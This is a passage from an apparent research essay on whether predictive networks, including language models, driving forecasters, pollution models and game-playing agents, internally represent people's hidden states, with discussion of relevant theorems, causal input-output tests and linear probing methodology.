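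The evidence comes from large language models as well as small networks trained for the purpose. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed. Linear probes recovered the belief states with peak $R^2$ values between 0.83 and 0.99. Writing the correct belief state into the activations left the predictions about as good as before, while writing in an unrelated one made them much worse.

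The models' accuracy alone would not have shown this. On four representative processes, one of the models predicted about as well as a formula that uses only the last 4 to 11 symbols. For Mess3, Balcells and colleagues note that no linear probe can distinguish the belief from the next-symbol forecast, because each is a linear function of the other. This is the same objection the skeptic raised to the traffic estimate, and it has the same remedy, which is to study cases where different beliefs lead to the same forecast.

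### Separate beliefs about separate people

A network could represent drivers and the weather separately, or represent every combination of the two. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) compared these options by running five hidden processes in parallel and merging their outputs into a single symbol. A joint belief about all five takes 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs take 10. The trained network used about 10, although nothing in its data labeled the processes. When the processes were inseparable, networks still began with separate beliefs, which made their predictions somewhat less accurate, and they added dimensions later.

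Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, found the same preference when the processes, which they call agents, respond to each other. Linear probes recovered a separate belief about each of two agents with $R^2$ of at least 0.992. Replacing the belief about one agent moved the network's prediction about 98 percent of the way to the new target, though this did not work for every process they tried. Separate beliefs need fewer dimensions than a joint belief, and the gap grows quickly with the number of agents. For five agents passing messages through a central hub, separate beliefs take 40 dimensions, compared with 59,048 for a joint belief.

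These agents are automata that use a memory to turn inputs into outputs, and they have no goals. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any joint process, including wind and temperature, can be described as agents in a feedback loop. Separate beliefs about several "agents" are therefore evidence of latent states at most, and don't prove that networks learn agent models.

Their experiment on hidden actions is more relevant to unfixed human decisions, which usually do not appear in a predictor's data. Removing one agent's actions from the sequence entangled the beliefs about the two agents. An exact belief then took about 22 dimensions instead of 8, and the networks needed an average of 27 instead of 16 to account for 95 percent of the variation in their activations. An air-quality network that never observes drivers' choices may likewise hold a joint estimate of traffic and weather. If that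 estimate is linear, a linear probe could still read the traffic part by adding up probabilities across kinds of weather. Removing the traffic part without damaging the weather estimate would be much harder.

### Whether accurate forecasts determine the internal form

Researchers would know what to look for if accuracy forced every good predictor into the same internal form. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) comes close to showing this for networks that predict the next token. If the outputs are varied enough, the network's representation of a text equals a linear function of $\log P(c \mid \text{text})$, the log probabilities of the hidden concepts $c$ behind the text, plus a correction. The correction shrinks as the text comes closer to determining the concepts. Air-quality data usually leave drivers' choices uncertain, so the correction could be large, and the theorem gives little assurance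 that a linear probe would work there.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) examines whether networks that assign similar probabilities to a list of labels also have similar representations. If two networks give exactly the same probabilities, and their representations span all the available dimensions, a linear map turns one network's final representation into the other's. But Nielsen and colleagues also construct pairs of networks whose probabilities are arbitrarily close, but no linear map connects their representations. They found substantial differences between the representations of image classifiers that performed about equally well, although wider networks were more alike in synthetic tests.

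No trained network matches the best forecast exactly, so the second case is the realistic one. A linear probe could find an estimate of traffic in one air-quality network but not in another that is equally accurate. Even the result for exact matches requires more labels than dimensions, and a network that predicts only "breach" or "no breach" has two labels.

### Theorems about robust and general agents

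Other theorems assume competence across many situations. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider a system that makes a decision to maximize a score. The decision must not affect the environment. This condition suits a passive predictor, and the paper lists classification and regression as examples. Suppose the system is told which local intervention, or random mixture of local interventions, has been applied to the environment's variables, and that it performs nearly as well as possible under all of them. Then, except in finely tuned cases, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the score, including variables it never observes.

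The proof uses the points where the best decision changes. For example, suppose a forecaster must call "breach" or "no breach" in a city that forces heavy traffic on a fraction $r$ of days and light traffic on the rest. If the probability of a breach is $0.1 + 0.5r$, the best call switches at $r = 0.8$. That switching point gives one equation relating the breach probabilities in heavy and light traffic. Enough such points determine the whole model.

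An air-quality network would meet the theorem's condition only if it also forecast well after someone forced the roads to empty, reversed drivers' choices or changed the wind. Most developers would vary little besides the scenario input. Richens and Everitt expect that a smaller set of interventions would still reveal part of the causal model, but their theorem does not establish which part. The theorem also concerns the information in the system's decisions and does not show how the network stores it. The causal model could represent drivers' response to the charge as a fixed mechanism, without representing their goals or beliefs.

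Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related theorem about systems that pursue goals. The environment must have finitely many states, all fully observed and all reachable from one another, and its rules must not change. If an agent achieves every goal of up to $n$ steps at least $1 - \delta$ times as often as the best possible agent, then its choices determine each transition probability $P$ to within

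$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.5$, $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.11. The method is to offer the agent two incompatible goals and infer from its choice which is easier to achieve.

This theorem does not cover scenario-conditioned predictors, which choose no actions and rarely observe the full state of a city. Richens and colleagues separately describe passive oracles as essentially world models already. They also prove that an agent whose goals depend only on the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. They caution that, where their main theorem does apply, it shows that the agent's behavior encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

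*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) studies the setting closest to the present case. The system sees a history but not the full state of the environment. Someone prescribes a sequence of actions, and the system bets on whether a given event will follow. The bet does not affect the environment. If the prescribed action is the charge and the event is a breach, the system is a scenario-conditioned predictor with a yes-or-no output. Nayebi requires good performance only on average over the bets, which is a weaker condition than good performance on every bet.

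Nayebi proves that such a system cannot do well while merging histories that call for opposite, confident bets. But even perfect bets may reveal little about the underlying probabilities. In the congestion charge example, the forecasts of 0.25 for working days and 0.125 for holidays both make "no breach" the better bet, so a system could treat both kinds of day alike and still bet perfectly. Comparing each forecast with a lottery that pays out with probability 0.2 would separate them, and Nayebi shows that enough such comparisons recover the probabilities. Log loss has a similar effect, because it penalizes any departure from the right probability.

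The memory theorem implies that a scenario input that changes people's behavior can itself force a predictor to distinguish pollution caused by people from pollution caused by the weather. Suppose that on two mornings a breach has probability 0.6 without the charge, on one because of heavy traffic and on the other because the air is still. The charge would cut the probability to 0.25 on the morning with heavy traffic and leave it at 0.6 on the still one. A system that predicts only uncharged days can treat these mornings as the same, but one that must also predict charged days has to distinguish them, because the correct bets under the charge are opposite. If it merged the mornings, it would lose on average at least a sixth of its possible success on these bets.

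The theorem does not determine how the network encodes that distinction. Under further assumptions, Nayebi shows that two successful systems keep the same distinctions, up to a relabeling of their internal states. No theorem of this type can show that a system makes distinctions its tests never require. For example, if the only incentive that varies in the training data is the charge for entering the zone, an agent model has no advantage over a stored curve of traffic against price.

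## Tests that use only a network's inputs and outputs

When the training data don't show what a network contains, the simplest way to learn more is to change one input and see how the forecast changes. These tests don't require access to activations, so outsiders can run them even if the developer keeps the network's internals private. They are most advanced in driving, where engineers routinely enter one car's planned path and use the network to forecast what the surrounding cars will do.

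### How far a plan shifts a forecast

Waymo, the self-driving company, built an early network of this kind, described in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021). It was trained on 19 million recorded scenes, equivalent to 18 years of continuous driving. The network receives the map, the traffic lights, the recent movements of all road users, and the complete future path of one vehicle, the query car. For each nearby car, it returns a probability distribution over paths for the next 15 seconds. In training, the query car's path is the one it actually took. Five percent of the training examples omit this path, so the same network can also forecast without one.

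The difference between the two forecasts measures how much the plan matters. If $s^A$ is the query car's path and $S^B$ is the unknown path of another car, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int p(s^B \mid s^A)\, \log \frac{p(s^B \mid s^A)}{p(s^B)}\, ds^B$$

This measure is zero if the plan doesn't change the forecast for the other car. A plan to change lanes just in front of that car should produce a large value, because the forecast shifts toward braking. Averaging the measure over all the paths the query car might take gives the mutual information between the two cars' futures. Tolstaya and colleagues use this average to score how strongly two drivers interact.

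Supplying the query path reduced the average position error by 10 percent across more than 8 million pairs of cars, and the improvement was larger for pairs with high scores. The network therefore contains information about how two drivers' paths relate, but this does not mean that one driver is reacting to the other. In one example, the measure flagged two cars in parallel lanes as interacting when they had slowed down together because a traffic light had changed. Tolstaya and colleagues acknowledge that their network cannot distinguish correlation from causation. Mutual information is also symmetric, so the score would be the same whichever driver was influencing the other.

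*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied the same divergence to a public dataset of Waymo's recordings. The divergence exceeded 10 for 73 percent of pairs in the interactive part and 48 percent in the standard part. Interaction is unlikely to be that strong in nearly half of ordinary pairs, so some of the divergence probably comes from shared causes such as traffic lights.

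### A crash that the forecast rules out

Tang and colleagues showed in a simulation that mistaking correlation for influence can hide a collision. Two cars are each 15 meters from the point where their paths cross. A human drives one at 8 meters per second, and a robot drives the other at 5. The simulated human follows a standard formula for driver behavior, in which the car due to arrive first has the right of way and the other prepares to stop. Random noise makes each run different. At these speeds the human would arrive first, but the robot plans to accelerate hard until it reaches 10 meters per second. It would then reach the crossing after 1.75 seconds, and the human, at a steady speed, after about 1.9. The robot becomes the car due to arrive first only after about three quarters of a second, when the human has nine meters left to stop.

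For the conditional forecast, Tang and colleagues simulated encounters in which the formula governed both cars, and gave weight to those that matched the robot's planned path. In this forecast, the human always yielded and the cars never collided. In a second set of simulations, the robot followed its plan regardless of what the human did. The human sometimes did not yield, and when they did, they started braking much later than the conditional forecast implied.

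The explanation is that a driver who follows the formula accelerates toward the crossing only if the other car has fallen behind, so the acceleration is evidence that the other car gave way. The robot will accelerate whatever the human does, so its acceleration is not evidence that the human gave way.

Tang and colleagues devised a test for this error that needs only recorded data. A driver cannot react now to something the robot will do in five seconds. If the robot's plan is set from outside, changing its later part should therefore not change the forecast for earlier moments. They call this temporal independence.

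To measure violations, they used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. They cut a six-second plan into three segments and calculated how much each segment improves the forecast for the first two seconds:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}} \bigl(\nu(S \cup \{i\}) - \nu(S)\bigr)$$

Here $N$ is the set of $n = 3$ segments, and $\nu(S)$ is the forecast's accuracy when only the segments in $S$ come from the path the car really took. The other segments are samples from a second network that predicts the car's path without knowing the plan. The formula averages the benefit of adding segment $i$ over the four possible combinations of the other two. The first segment may help, but the second and third should contribute nothing.

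Tang and colleagues applied the test to Trajectron++, a forecasting network that accepts a robot's plan, using a driving dataset called nuScenes. The table shows how much each segment reduced the average position error in the first two seconds:

| Segment of the plan | Original network | Network with one input route blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 seconds | 0.0148 | 0.0053 |
| 2–4 seconds | 0.0049 | 0.0000 |
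| 4–6 seconds | 0.0044 | 0.0000 |

In the original network, each of the later segments contributed about a third as much as the first. This happened because Trajectron++ compresses the whole plan into a summary that affects every step of its forecast. It also feeds the plan into the forecast one step at a time, which is harmless. Blocking the summary removed nearly all of the violation. The standard deviations of the contributions were several times larger than their averages. Tang and colleagues expect the bias to show mainly in highly interactive scenes, which are a small part of real traffic.

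The faulty version would have scored better on ordinary accuracy measures. It improved a likelihood-based score by 13.4 percent over a network that received no plan, while the repaired version improved it by only 4.8 percent. Seff, Cera and colleagues (2023), in *MotionLM*, found the same pattern in a later Waymo network. Revealing the whole plan in advance raised a standard accuracy score by 8.2 percent, while revealing it step by step raised it by 3.7 percent. They attribute much of the extra gain to predictions that would make no sense as reactions. Suppose a robot car is waiting behind another car and is evaluating a plan to drive forward. A network that receives the whole plan may predict that the car in front will move too, because in recordings a waiting car usually sets off after the one ahead of it has gone. If the robot car acted on that prediction, it would drive into the car in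 front.

If a network violates temporal independence, that is good evidence that it stores information about people. The end of a plan cannot physically affect the first two seconds, so the network must be using the plan as evidence about what other drivers were doing, or about something everyone was responding to. This requires some information about how drivers choose their paths, for example that drivers who accelerate into a crossing have usually been let through. Some of that information is about the driver of the query car, even though the user supplies that car's path.

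The violation does not show which grade of human model the network contains. Either a stored list of paths that often occur together or a regularity about traffic lights would be enough to cause it. Passing the test does not rule out a human model either. The repaired Trajectron++ still forecasts how people respond to the plan as it unfolds, which requires information about people.

The test needs more care when the decision is a policy, because the people affected often know about it in advance. A driver who hears that a congestion charge starts on Friday may run errands by car on Thursday, so a good forecast for Thursday should depend on Friday's charge. The test would still work in a city whose officials decide each morning, without warning, whether to charge drivers that day. If changing Friday's charge there altered the forecast for the Monday before, the network would be treating the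 charge as evidence about the officials or about the kind of week they expected.

### Planners that reveal the plan step by step

The 2026 self-driving planners described earlier largely avoid this violation. *INTERACT* overwrites the car's own token after each step, so the forecast for any moment depends only on earlier parts of the plan. This is closer to an intervention than to exact conditioning on the plan, which is what the paper calls it. Exact conditioning would also give more weight to futures in which a driver would be likely to choose that plan.

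Removing the violation does not make a forecast reliable. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* tested five planners on 20 simulated merges from an on-ramp. The proposed planner had no collisions. Three others that also took the car's own plan into account collided in 15 to 25 percent of runs, and one that ignored the car's influence on other cars collided in 10 percent. All five used the same step-by-step predictor, so the difference came from how they used its forecasts. One of the four that collided considered only the most likely path for each nearby car, which made it overestimate how likely others were to yield.

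When a plan is revealed step by step, the network can also still treat the earlier steps as evidence. Suppose the inputs omit a traffic light, and the robot plans to set off after one second. In recordings, a car that sets off usually has a green light, so the network may predict that the cars in the next lane will set off a moment later. The network passes the test because no later part of the plan has affected an earlier forecast. But its forecast is still conditional, because it uses the robot's movement as evidence of a green light, and setting off on red would not change the light.

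Seff and colleagues accept this limit and say their method approximates an intervention when there are no such hidden causes. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) states that the conditional and interventional forecasts agree if the network receives the full state of the environment and nothing unobserved influences both the action and the outcome. Traffic data rarely meet this condition, since drivers respond to gestures and glances that no sensor records. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) warns that supplying an action to a model is not enough to identify how the world would respond to an intervention that nobody chose.

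The strictest test so far comes from traffic simulation. An engineer might privately instruct one simulated car to cut in late, and the other cars should react only once they can see it move. In *CaFe*, Tung, Phoolari and colleagues (2026) run each scene twice with the same random numbers. In the second run, they delete the instruction but make the car repeat its earlier movements exactly. If any other car behaves differently, information about the instruction must have reached it by a route other than visible motion. Because the random numbers match, a simulator without leaks scores exactly zero. By contrast, randomness in the outputs kept some of Tang and colleagues' Shapley values away from zero even after the repair.

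Giving every car access to all the instructions displaced 83 percent of nearby uninstructed cars by more than half a meter after eight seconds. Letting cars read one another's planned paths displaced 27 percent. Tung and colleagues propose a design that shows each car only forecasts of the other cars made without any instructions. This design displaced none and had about the same realism score as the one that shared planned paths. Because the leaked intentions came from the engineer, these figures measure how information about a driver's intention spreads through a simulator, not whether the simulator inferred intentions for itself.

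### Pollution forecasts during the 2020 lockdowns

Pollution models are a more revealing case than driving networks, which are trained to predict people and so would be expected to contain information about them. The pandemic provided a natural experiment because in March 2020 governments changed the behavior of whole populations within days, while the weather varied as usual.

Petetin, Bowdalo and colleagues (2020), in *Meteorology-normalized impact of the COVID-19 lockdown upon NO2 pollution in Spain*, trained models to predict daily nitrogen dioxide levels at monitoring stations. The models used gradient boosting, which combines many decision trees, rather than neural networks, but the same input-output reasoning applies. Each model received twelve weather variables, including temperature, wind and sunlight, along with the date, the day of the year and the day of the week, but no measure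 of traffic.

Petetin and colleagues trained the models on data from 2017 to 2019, checked them on the first ten weeks of 2020, before the lockdown, and repeated the procedure for the same months of four earlier years. The predictions were 4 percent too high on average and had a correlation of 0.86 with the measurements. But between March 14 and April 23, measured nitrogen dioxide averaged 50 percent below the predicted level.

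Grange, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 lockdowns highlight a risk of increasing ozone pollution*, made a similar comparison at 246 monitoring sites in 102 European urban areas. Nitrogen dioxide was about a third lower than their estimate of what would have happened without lockdowns. Ozone increased, which they attribute to the lower nitrogen dioxide. A general tendency to overestimate pollution would not produce errors in opposite directions, so the ozone result supports the view that changes in emissions caused the gap.

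The Spanish models had performed well just before the lockdown and received the actual weather during it, but no input showed that people had stopped driving. They kept predicting the pollution usual for that weather and time of year, which includes exhaust from ordinary traffic. Normal human activity was therefore built into the models, although none of their inputs described it. The pattern of the errors supports this explanation. In the largest cities, measured pollution fell further below the predictions at stations beside busy roads than at other urban stations, and across the country the gap was larger in the later phases of the lockdown than in the first.

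The models' inputs are better evidence of which grade of human model was present than the size of the error is. Even a detailed agent model of every Spanish commuter would have predicted normal traffic if its inputs had contained nothing about the lockdown. Only the calendar inputs carried much information about people, and Petetin and colleagues included the weekday and the day of the year partly to represent regular changes in emissions. Without recent traffic or pollution readings, the models had almost no information about how the number of people driving differed from one Tuesday to another. They also had no input through which a fine or a closed office could affect the forecast. Stored weekly and seasonal patterns explain everything the models did, so they are a clear case of an aggregate regularity.

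The same event could reveal more about a network that also received the previous day's readings. If the network estimated how many people were driving, its error should be large on the first day of lockdown and then shrink. A network that predicted that today would resemble yesterday would improve too, but it would make errors after windy days, because wind can make the air clean even when traffic is heavy. A network with a separate estimate of traffic would allow for that. If the network also received the rules and fines, an agent model might predict part of the fall in pollution before any new readings arrived.

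It therefore helps to check an air-quality forecaster's inputs before testing it. A network that receives an emissions inventory, an estimate of how much each source emits, already has a summary of human behavior and would gain less from learning its own. If the inventory described a normal year, forecasts during a lockdown would be wrong because of an error in the network's inputs.

### Changing what people stand to gain

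Researchers have to change incentives to find an agent model. The economist Robert Lucas explained why in 1976, in an argument now called the Lucas critique. Economists estimate statistical relationships from periods when people were responding to particular policies. If the policy changes, people change their behavior, and the old relationship may no longer hold. In the standard example, postwar records seemed to show that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Once people expected the inflation, they allowed for it in wages and prices, and the apparent tradeoff broke down.

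In the incentive-change test, researchers leave the record of past behavior in the inputs unchanged, alter only what people stand to gain, and check whether the predicted choices change correctly. A network with an accurate agent model should adapt to the new incentives, while one that has stored an aggregate regularity should fail to predict the new choices. Researchers keep the record fixed because a network might otherwise respond to altered traffic readings and appear to be responding to the incentive.

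Suppose drivers in a city value their time at 30 cents a minute. Driving through the charging zone takes 20 minutes and costs $9, and the highway around it takes 50 minutes and is free. Counting time as money, each route costs $15, so drivers split evenly between them. If the charge rises to $15, the zone route costs $21 and most drivers take the highway. A stored curve of traffic against price could also predict that shift.

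The combinations are more informative. A $6 toll on the highway would raise its cost to $21 and restore the even split. Roadworks that added 20 minutes would do the same, since 20 minutes are also worth $6. A network that predicted both results without having seen either combination in training would be treating money and time as parts of a single cost, but it might still be adding up separately learned effects of price and delay. Closing the highway would help rule this out, because the toll on a closed road should no longer affect anyone's choice, whereas a simple sum would still include it.

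In an air-quality network, researchers would have to infer the predicted choices from the predicted pollution beside each road. Nitrogen dioxide would suit this better than fine particles, because traffic is a major source of nitrogen dioxide but accounts for only a small share of New York's fine-particle emissions.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) reports an experiment close to this test. Its model takes the first half of an agent's path as input and predicts the agent's destination. The model has separate internal channels for the agent's desires and beliefs, including beliefs about which places are open. The researchers changed the belief about the true destination to "closed" and marked similar places as open, leaving the desires and the path unchanged. The predicted probability of the original destination reliably fell, including for agents that were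 new to the model.

This result covers only the direction of the change, and a forecast can move in the right direction by the wrong amount. The designers also built and labeled the belief channel, so the experiment confirms that their design works but not that ordinary training produces an agent model. A test that used only inputs and outputs would have to give the closure as an ordinary input to a network without such channels.

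### What counts as the correct answer

The incentive-change test requires researchers to know how people would actually respond, and past behavior may not be enough to determine this. Bellot and colleagues derive limits on how well an agent's behavior in one setting can predict its behavior in a new one. In their medical example, introduced earlier, an AI system chooses between two treatments. Another drug then fixes every patient's blood pressure at one level, and researchers must predict which treatment the system would now consider better.

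About 40 percent of patients already had that blood pressure, so the records show how they respond. The second treatment succeeded for all of them and the first for half, which adds 20 percentage points to the second treatment's advantage across all patients. The records do not show how the other 60 percent would respond at the new blood pressure. At the extremes, all of them would recover with the second treatment and none with the first, or the reverse, so the second treatment's overall advantage could be anywhere from −40 to +80 points. An observer therefore could not rule out either choice, even knowing that the system had learned the records perfectly and always chose the treatment it expected to work best.

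Likewise, records of how drivers responded to charges on the zone do not determine how they would respond to a highway toll that no one has tried. Researchers would need an independent answer, which they could get by waiting for a city to introduce such a toll after the training data end, or by simulating a city and writing the drivers' goals themselves. The simulation gives exact answers, but success in it may not carry over to real commuters.

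Bellot and colleagues' results also suggest which tests would be most informative. If 95 percent of the patients had already had the new blood pressure, the unknown responses could change the advantage by only 5 points either way. Evidence from several environments narrows this range further. A network trained on many cities with varied tolls and roadworks is therefore a better subject than one trained on a single city with a single charge. Bellot and colleagues prove that if an agent learns that something will change but not how, its earlier behavior rules out none of its possible decisions. The network's inputs must therefore describe the new incentive specifically, using variables whose meaning it could have learned in training.

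These proofs assume that agents choose what they expect to be best. It is harder to rule anything out if we allow for agents that don't, such as habitual commuters.

### Different networks with identical outputs

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still work differently inside. One might estimate the number of cars and calculate pollution from it, while the other calculates pollution directly from the inputs. No test of inputs and outputs can distinguish them, so researchers can't use such tests to determine whether a network contains an estimate they could find and edit.

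How much the internal difference between the two networks matters depends on why someone is testing them. The networks are equally useful for manipulating commuters, because they give the same forecast for every charge and announcement. But their identical outputs provide little reassurance that neither contains a model of a person that could itself suffer.

Outputs can still show that a network contains some information. If a forecast reflects facts about drivers that the inputs did not supply, the network must have stored those facts in some form. The violation in Trajectron++ is therefore informative, even though many internal mechanisms could have produced it. Outputs can also make some mechanisms implausible. Correct answers to many new combinations of tolls, delays and closures would be evidence against a memorized table and suggest that the network calculates something like the money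 and time each route would take.

A failed search is less informative. Researchers may have chosen inputs for which the relevant information makes no difference, such as when the wind is strong enough to disperse the exhaust from any amount of traffic. The network might also estimate the number of commuters but not use that estimate in its forecast, in which case no choice of inputs would reveal the estimate.

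## Probing: reading information about people from activations

Researchers with access to a network's activations can look for an estimate of people's behavior, whether or not that estimate affects the forecast. They usually use a linear probe, which is easy to train, but its score means little without several comparisons.

### How to build a probe

Suppose the air-quality network receives the date, the weather, the charge and the morning's pollution readings, and forecasts the evening's pollution. Researchers want to know whether it estimates how many people drove into the zone that morning. They could build a probe in four steps:

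1. Count cars with cameras at the edge of the zone, whose records the network never receives, and label each morning "heavy" or "light".
2. Run the trained network on each morning's inputs and save the activations of one layer, perhaps 128 numbers.
3. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the label from those numbers, leaving the network itself unchanged.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on mornings left out of the third step. It is best to leave out whole weeks, because neighboring days have similar weather and traffic, and the probe could otherwise score well by recognizing them.

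If $h$ is the list of activations, the classifier computes

$$p(\text{heavy} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Researchers fit the probe by choosing the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ that give the lowest log loss on the labeled mornings, then repeat this for the other layers. They favor linear probes because a weighted sum has little capacity to compute the traffic level on its own.

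Probes are poorly suited to finding aggregate regularities. The network receives the date, so its activations probably encode which days are Sundays. A probe trained on traffic labels would learn that traffic is light on Sundays, even if the network's weights contained no such pattern. A latent human state is a better target, because it can't be inferred from the date. To detect an agent model, researchers would need several probes, such as one for each route's travel time and one for the share of drivers taking it, and then evidence that the network derives the shares from the travel times.

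### What the score has to beat

If the network has no randomness, its activations are a function of its inputs $x$. They therefore cannot contain more information about the morning's traffic $Z$ than the inputs do:

$$I(Z;h) \le I(Z;x)$$

The network can make this information easier to read but cannot add to it, so researchers should also train the same probe on the raw inputs for comparison. In the earlier example with roadside sensors, the evidence about traffic was a weighted sum of the readings, so a linear probe could compute it directly from them. A probe on the activations should do better only where the inputs have to be combined nonlinearly, for example because wind changes what a pollution reading implies about traffic.

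The next comparison is with an untrained network of the same design, whose weights are still random. Random layers also combine their inputs in complicated ways, and some of those combinations happen to help a probe. Only an improvement over the probe's results on this network is evidence that training made the information easier to read.

Researchers also need to know how much a probe can simply memorize. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with labels that mean nothing. Their probes read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of a language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies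 the probe's selectivity:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes predicted parts of speech about equally well, but the largest could memorize random labels nearly as well as it learned the real ones. On a harder grammatical task, a probe of the same size learned the random labels slightly better than the real ones. *Pareto Probing* (2020) argues that researchers can game any comparison that ignores the tradeoff between a probe's accuracy and complexity. Reporting accuracy for probes of several sizes would make gaming harder.

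Traffic varies with the calendar, so probes for traffic labels need calendar-based controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) had a similar problem with language models, because the property its probes predicted was more common early in a chain of reasoning than late. One control gave every state at the same position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 of the paper's main probes beat the shuffled version.

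For air quality, the hour of the week would replace position. Researchers could shuffle the traffic labels among all the Tuesdays at 8 a.m., which would preserve how busy that hour usually is but remove the information about which Tuesdays were busiest. A probe that beats this control has detected something that varies from one Tuesday to the next. That could be the weather, since more people may drive in the rain, so the comparison with raw inputs is still necessary.

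Selectivity also has weaknesses. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.5 percent on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on parts of speech. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. If the activations make each word easy to identify, they also make it easy for a probe to memorize a label for each word.

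A probe can have high selectivity even when the network doesn't encode the property itself. The probe that detected school holidays rather than people working from home, for example, would still do much better on the real labels than on random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the network encodes the property.

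### Player skill in a chess network

Work on chess gave an early demonstration that a network can infer a hidden property of people. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The networks received each game as text and learned to predict the next character, without being given the rules or the players' Elo ratings, which measure skill.

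Karvonen trained a probe to predict the white player's rating from activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. This difference is hard to interpret because most ratings lay between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor guess would have a fairly small error. Karvonen therefore trained another probe to separate players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. It was correct 90.5 percent of the time on the larger network and 69.3 percent on an untrained copy.

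The 21-point gap is good evidence that training made skill easier to read. But leaving out average players made the task easier, so the 90.5 percent does not measure how well the network could rank ordinary opponents. A probe trained on simple facts about the moves, such as how often a player gives away a piece, would have been another useful comparison.

Karvonen also changed the network's estimate of player skill to see whether its play would change. He computed a skill direction by subtracting the network's average activations in 2,000 games by weak players from its average activations in 2,000 games by strong players. He then added this direction to the activations while the network played 5,000 games against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish, each starting from a board scrambled by 20 random moves. The network's win rate, counting draws as half a win, rose from 16.7 to 43.2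 percent. A direction taken from the probe's weights raised it to 42.2 percent. From the normal starting position, adding the skill direction raised the win rate only from 69.6 to 72.3 percent, but subtracting it reduced the rate to 11.9 percent.

Karvonen's explanation for the large gain on scrambled boards is that random moves look like those of weak players, so the network, which was trained to continue human games, continues these badly. Consistent with this, the probe classified 99.4 percent of 4,000 scrambled games as low-skill. The error is confusing a conditional prediction with an interventional one, because the network treated moves imposed by a random process as evidence about the players.

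The chess network therefore contains a latent human state and uses it. The experiment doesn't show that the network contains an agent model, because the skill estimate might only select among stored styles of play. The result carries over better to driving networks than to air-quality networks. A chess network has to predict human moves, so estimating skill directly improves its predictions, whereas estimating traffic helps an air-quality network only because traffic affects pollution.

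### Partners in a cooking game

A cooperative game lets researchers vary how much a network gains from modeling someone. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) used a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare ingredients and serve soup. One cook was a recurrent network with a memory of 128 numbers. The other was a software partner that might be fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving, or the reverse. The network earned rewards for soup and could learn its partner's speeds only by observation.

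Mon-Williams and colleagues trained the network under three conditions. In the main condition, it trained with many partners and could determine which task its partner worked on. In the second, it trained with only one partner. In the third, it trained with many partners but could not direct them. The network from the main condition also cooperated well with new partners. It delivered more soup than the network trained with a single partner, and tended to give its partners the task they were faster at.

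Mon-Williams and colleagues then trained linear probes to read the partner's speed at each task from the network's memory. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Their accuracy rose during the episode in all three conditions. It rose most when the network had trained with many partners and could direct them, and least when it could not direct them. The researchers plot these accuracies but do not state the values.

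The probe results therefore don't fully support the words "only when it matters" in the title. Information about partners was easiest to read when the network could act on it, but some was present even when it could not. Training with only one partner did not reward learning how partners differ, yet a probe could read more about partners' speeds from the memory of a network trained this way than from the memory of the network without control. This is probably because a recurrent network's memory retains traces of recent events, including how often the partner moved. Probing an untrained recurrent network would have shown how much a probe could learn from such traces. The comparison with random numbers could not show this because random numbers contain no such traces.

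The probes could have learned to recognize individual partners without finding a general code for speed. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained them on 16 episodes with each partner and tested them on four more with the same partners. Each set of probes covered 46 partners and took 128 numbers as input, which is generally enough for a linear probe to fit any labels for the 46 partners if their average activations are distinct. Testing the probes on partners left out of their training would rule out this kind of memorization. Also, a network that keeps sending its partner to prepare ingredients probably has that decision in its memory, and a probe could use the decision to tell which task the partner is faster at. This may explain part of the advantage of the network with control.

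Nayebi's result about prescribed actions suggests that a scenario-conditioned predictor, although it does not tell anyone what to do, would similarly benefit from distinguishing between people if it must forecast pollution under several charges. Researchers could test this by comparing a network trained on a city where the charge varies with one trained on a city where it never changes. If the cooking result carries over, information about drivers should be easier to read from the first network.

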